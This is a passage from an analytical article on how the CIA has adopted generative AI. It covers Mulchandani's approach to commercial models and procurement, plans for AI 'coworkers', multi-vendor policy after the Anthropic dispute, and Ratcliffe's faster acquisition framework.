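Mulchandani would not tell Bajak whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks. But in April 2025, two months before Mulchandani left, Raman, the agency's AI chief, said it was already in use on top secret systems, where it summarised material, helped with searches and suggested "counter-assumptions" to analysts' arguments, The Washington Times (2025) reported. She imagined AI assistants going through reports from thousands of sources, with a human still involved. These uses all fit the co-pilot model.

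The plans the CIA announced a year later fit his view less well. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, said it would build AI "coworkers" into its analysis platforms. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), these will compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, which could make Mulchandani's sourcing rule easier to enforce. They will also help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment. Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but drafting a conclusion seems to require some of that thinking. An analyst who starts from a drafted judgment is likely to edit it and may never consider what she would have concluded on her own.

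Ellis also said that in 2025 the CIA had more than 300 AI projects and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous", but Defense One reports only Ellis's statement that AI generated it. None of the three gives the report's subject or says whether a person reviewed it before it went out. If nobody did, the CIA went beyond anything Mulchandani had recommended in public, but if an analyst checked every line, the report was a modest extension of Osiris.

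The tone among CIA leaders has also changed. Beieler had been in no hurry, but Ratcliffe said in mid-2026 that the agency could not wait for "a risk-free approach" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Some CIA technologists sound more tentative. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) acknowledges that its ideas for AI-era spying depend on substantial advances in how AI handles large and varied datasets.

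Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. He has said that humans will keep making the important decisions. It may be harder for humans to keep checking the agents' work. If an officer had ten agents that each produced a draft with 40 citations every day, checking every citation at three minutes each would take her 20 hours a day. Software could do some of the checking, such as confirming that a quoted sentence appears in the cited article. She would still have to decide whether the newspapers cited in the ten drafts were lying.

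## How did he want the CIA to buy commercial AI, and what has happened since?

Osiris ran on models from commercial companies, and Mulchandani thought the CIA could not do without such companies. "We are nothing without the private industry", he told the CIA's podcast in 2023. Funding figures support his view. Leading AI model companies raised $178 billion in venture funding in the first quarter of 2026, according to War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy. The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for all of fiscal year 2027 for AI and for connecting the command systems of the armed forces. The CIA's budget is much smaller than the Pentagon's, so the agency is unlikely to build models as good as the ones it can buy.

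In Metis Strategy's *The CIA's CTO Nand Mulchandani on AI, National Security* (2024), Mulchandani said that the CIA's culture had kept it from engaging with the technology industry as deeply as it needed to, and that changing this was one of his main tasks.

### Six feet of approvals

The CIA keeps its needs secret, so companies that want to sell to it don't know what to offer, The Star reported in January 2025. A company that guesses right still has to get through the bureaucracy. Mulchandani unfurled a six-foot chart of the approvals and other steps required to get a contract.

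Officials had added each rule for a reason, such as a problem with an earlier contract, but even sensible rules can add up to a long delay. For example, if a contract needs 30 approvals, one after another, and each takes two weeks, the company waits 60 weeks. If each reviewer also has a 5% chance of sending the paperwork back, only about one contract in five will get through without being returned. Yet removing any one step saves just two weeks, and the official who removes it will take the blame if the old problem comes back, while nobody is blamed for the delay if the step stays.

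A large defence contractor can wait that long, and it employs people who know the chart well. Mulchandani told the podcast that a start-up's chief executive is wondering "can I make payroll next week?" Rules like these favour companies that are good at contracts, even if they aren't good at software.

By early 2025 the CIA was reviewing the rules and trying to cut some of them, which The Star expected to take years. The work is slow partly because it is hard to tell which rules are still useful. A check that has caught nothing for ten years may be useless, or it may be deterring people from cheating.

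The agency was also trying to tell companies more about its problems. Gallina, who then led the Directorate of Digital Innovation, said it had declassified some material to "expose a little bit" of what it was trying to solve, so that firms could compete for the work. Publishing these needs can show adversaries where the CIA is weak, but the agency can often avoid this by describing the problem more generally. For instance, it could ask for software that summarises Persian newspapers without revealing which ministry it is watching.

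Secrecy is probably less of an obstacle to buying generative AI than to most of the CIA's other purchases, because banks and law firms also want software that summarises documents. The approval process is a bigger obstacle, because the product may change several times while approval is pending.

In-Q-Tel, the venture fund that the CIA helped to found, invests in young companies so that technology useful to intelligence agencies gets built. It helped to expand Palantir, a data analytics company, and the firm that became Google Earth. But the CIA now hoped to attract established firms and start-ups with other backers. A company that already has investors and a finished product doesn't need In-Q-Tel's money, but it does need a customer who can sign a contract before the product is out of date.

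### The argument in *Software-Defined Warfare*

Mulchandani made his fullest public case for commercial methods in *Software-Defined Warfare* (Mulchandani and Shanahan, 2022), which he wrote with Shanahan, his former boss at the JAIC. The paper, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is about the Pentagon and its weapons. It came out in September 2022, during Mulchandani's first months at the CIA, so it is good evidence of how he thought, though not of what the agency did.

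In a "software-defined" system, central software runs a large number of cheap, interchangeable machines. Engineers used to name each computer in a data centre and repair it when it failed, but cloud companies now replace it. Mulchandani and Shanahan thought the Pentagon still bought too many machines that were hard to replace, and their main example was the aircraft carrier. A carrier costs more than $10 billion, a missile that could cripple it costs about $10 million, and the ships around it lose most of their purpose if it sinks.

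Their advice on vendors applies most directly to AI. They would put the data and common functions on a shared platform and let many companies build applications on it. The applications would connect through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are documented entry points that let one program call another. The Pentagon would own these interfaces, and any vendor could use them for free. Otherwise a vendor can lock in its customer, because the customer's data goes into the product and can't come out. They called this the "Roach Motel" problem, after an advertisement for a cockroach trap.

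Suppose an agency keeps 200 million documents in its own store, and a language model reads them through a common interface. Its engineers can change models by redirecting the connection and repeating their tests. If the documents are instead stored in one vendor's product and format, the engineers have to move and recheck all 200 million, so the agency will probably keep using an inferior model for years.

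Mulchandani and Shanahan also stressed that AI software is never finished. A drone's image recognition may work over the muddy fields of Eastern Europe but fail over the South China Sea, so someone has to keep retraining it. Traditional purchasing is better suited to tanks, which inspectors can accept once, than to AI models, which may need approval again after each update.

In a summary of *Software-defined warfare* for DefenseScoop, Shanahan and Mulchandani (2022) called the paper a framework and denied that it was a "recipe for success". Testing is one of the harder parts to get right. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, which cites the 2022 paper, accepts that the military needs this approach but warns that it brings enormous complexity. If an agency can choose among five models, four search tools and ten applications, it has 200 possible combinations, and a fault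 may appear in only one.

The preference for commercial software has since gained support. In *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare*, McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025) recommended making commercial software the Pentagon's default and improving testing facilities.

### Many models, no favourite

Mulchandani applied the same thinking to language models, saying in the 2024 interview that SecurityWeek carried that the CIA was "not tying our boat" to particular models or vendors. It was evaluating and using "practically all the high-runner LLMs", including both commercial models and open-source ones, which anyone can download and run. He didn't think any one lab was ahead, because models were "leapfrogging one another with each new release".

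He could have added that the best model depends on the job. As of late 2026, one model has the highest net score on the factual benchmark described earlier, but another gets the most questions right. An agency with several models can use one that guesses less to check names and dates, and one that guesses more to brainstorm. Competition should also keep prices down.

But using many models takes a lot of work, especially on secret networks. In Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that integrating AI into classified systems was "not just putting your software on a public cloud and having it work". The CIA's security assessments used to take at least nine months, according to Ratcliffe. If a better model appears every three months, an agency that spends nine months assessing each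 one will be about three models behind. It could approve a secure hosting service once and then add new models after a shorter test, but that test might miss problems.

Models also behave differently. An analyst used to seeing uncertain answers flagged may trust a replacement model's unflagged guesses, and instructions engineers refined for one model may work poorly with another. Each switch therefore requires new tests and some staff retraining.

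These costs matter less if the CIA tries many models but installs only a few. Trying a model on public newspapers is cheap compared with putting it on a top secret network. Adding a second model to that network is worth far more than adding a tenth, because it ends the agency's dependence on one supplier.

That dependence became a pressing issue in 2026. Anthropic refused to ease restrictions against using its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated its products a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic challenged this in court. Michael said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and wouldn't be again. In April, Ellis said the agency could not let "the whims of a single company" limit what it did with AI, and that it was looking to spread its business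 among several. Defense One linked the remarks to the dispute but noted that Ellis had not singled out Anthropic.

Ellis was defending much the same policy as Mulchandani, but he worried about a company's power to say no, whereas Mulchandani had worried about being stuck with a model that others had overtaken. In the Anthropic case, the government itself cut off the supply. If the CIA had relied on Anthropic alone, it would have had to replace its only supplier on the president's orders. Having several vendors protects against that too, though it wouldn't help much if they all adopted the same restrictions.

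### The two-year timeline

In 2024, Bajak asked Mulchandani about *Intelligence Innovation*, a Special Competitive Studies Project report by Usher, Kurata and colleagues (2024). They wanted intelligence agencies to start using generative AI tools across their organisations within two years. They thought the agencies felt pushed towards one of two extremes, either using commercial models for a few limited purposes or spending vast sums to build rivals to them. They recommended being an "agile adopter" instead, by licensing commercial models and either training them further on the agencies' own data or pairing them with small in-house models.

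They also wanted the agencies to share systems wherever possible, because 18 agencies working separately would end up with many small, weak models. To speed up buying, they suggested using special contracting powers more, including fixed-price deals of up to $100 million.

Mulchandani's approach was close to this, and Osiris, which one agency built for all 18, is the kind of sharing the group had in mind. The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the group drew on people from the same circle as Mulchandani. Meyerriecks, who had reviewed the CIA's technology for Burns, wrote parts of the text, and Michael Groen, Mulchandani's successor at the JAIC, was a senior adviser. Compartmentalization complicates the advice to train models on the agencies' own data.

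Mulchandani's reply that the CIA had beaten the timeline "by a big margin" was partly right. Usher and colleagues had asked agencies to begin using such tools at scale, and thousands of analysts already had Osiris. But Usher and colleagues also envisaged language models in every stage of intelligence work, from collection to delivery. Mulchandani acknowledged that much of the work of integrating AI into the CIA's systems remained, saying, "These are early days." When the two years ran out in April 2026, Ellis was still describing AI "coworkers" for analysts as a plan.

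### Faster buying under Ratcliffe

The largest publicly known changes to the CIA's purchasing came after Mulchandani left. On 9 February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced a new Acquisition Framework, with central vetting of vendors and a simpler process for authorising information technology. Ellis said the agency was "open for business", according to The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Community’s Acquisition Revolution*. Efstathia Fragogiannis, who had worked at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran procurement.

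Ratcliffe gave details on 30 June at a conference of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Before he took office, he said, buying a new technology for the whole agency took up to 24 months, not counting the security assessment. The CIA now aimed to complete most acquisitions within six months, partly by letting officials at the lowest possible level make decisions. That shortens a chart like Mulchandani's, since each decision goes through fewer people. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships would give companies a single point of contact, because the CIA had not coordinated its approaches to them well.

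Ratcliffe said the agency had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. In September, Ellis said it had completed more than 400 within its six-month target (Otto, 2026, *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*). The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach* described the cut in acquisition time from nearly three years to about six months as already achieved, but in his prepared remarks Ratcliffe said only that the agency was moving towards it.

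The totals are encouraging but hard to interpret. A small software licence and a classified AI platform each count as one acquisition, and the CIA has not said how many it previously completed within six months. It is also unclear whether the six-month target includes the security assessment. If it doesn't, and the assessment still takes nine months, a new model would reach analysts after 15 months. That is better than 33 months, but several newer versions would have been released by then.

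Ratcliffe also described the new Directorate of Mission Systems, which replaced the Directorate of Digital Innovation. He said the change was recent, and The Record dates it to 2025. The new directorate focuses on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. Offensive cyber work moved to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which became a mission center. Open-source work also moved, though Ratcliffe did not say where. The directorate was also running a "data sprint" to standardise the agency's data and bring it together.

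Mulchandani had argued for common platforms, and the CIA was already cutting back its rules while he was there. But neither the February announcement nor Ratcliffe's speech mentions him, and Ratcliffe had his own reasons to want these changes. At his confirmation hearing, he said the CIA "struggled to keep pace" as innovation moved to private companies.

At the same conference, AWS offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving work onto its cloud, and Amazon said the CIA would look to use them, according to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*. Old systems are expensive to leave, so the credits could save the agency a lot of money. But the "Roach Motel" warning was about this sort of offer. The credits pay for the move to AWS, and an agency that can choose among many models may still find it hard to leave the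 cloud they run on.

### "Smart risks"

Ratcliffe told his audience that the CIA would not "make perfect the enemy of good" and would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". Mulchandani had sounded more careful in 2024, when he said the agency had to be "very deterministic" about how it used generative AI because, "wielded incorrectly", the algorithms "can really hurt you".

The two men probably agree more than these quotations suggest. Mulchandani was talking about how analysts should use AI, and Ratcliffe mostly about how fast the agency should adopt it. Mulchandani was no more patient than Ratcliffe about adoption. Washington Technology's *DOD needs to modernize its software architecture for next-gen warfare, report says* (2022) quoted a passage in which he and Shanahan called for "more risk-tolerant organizations". Ratcliffe also said that good intelligence would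 always require good judgement and that "only people can decide which path to follow".

Delay is also a risk, and an agency that takes three years to buy software runs that risk even if no one formally accepts it. But correcting course works only for mistakes that someone notices and can undo. The CIA can switch off a bad summarising tool and lose some money and time, but it can't take back informants' names once a hastily approved system has leaked them. Ratcliffe said in the same speech that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". If that comparison is right, experimenting and correcting course is probably the wrong way to handle them.
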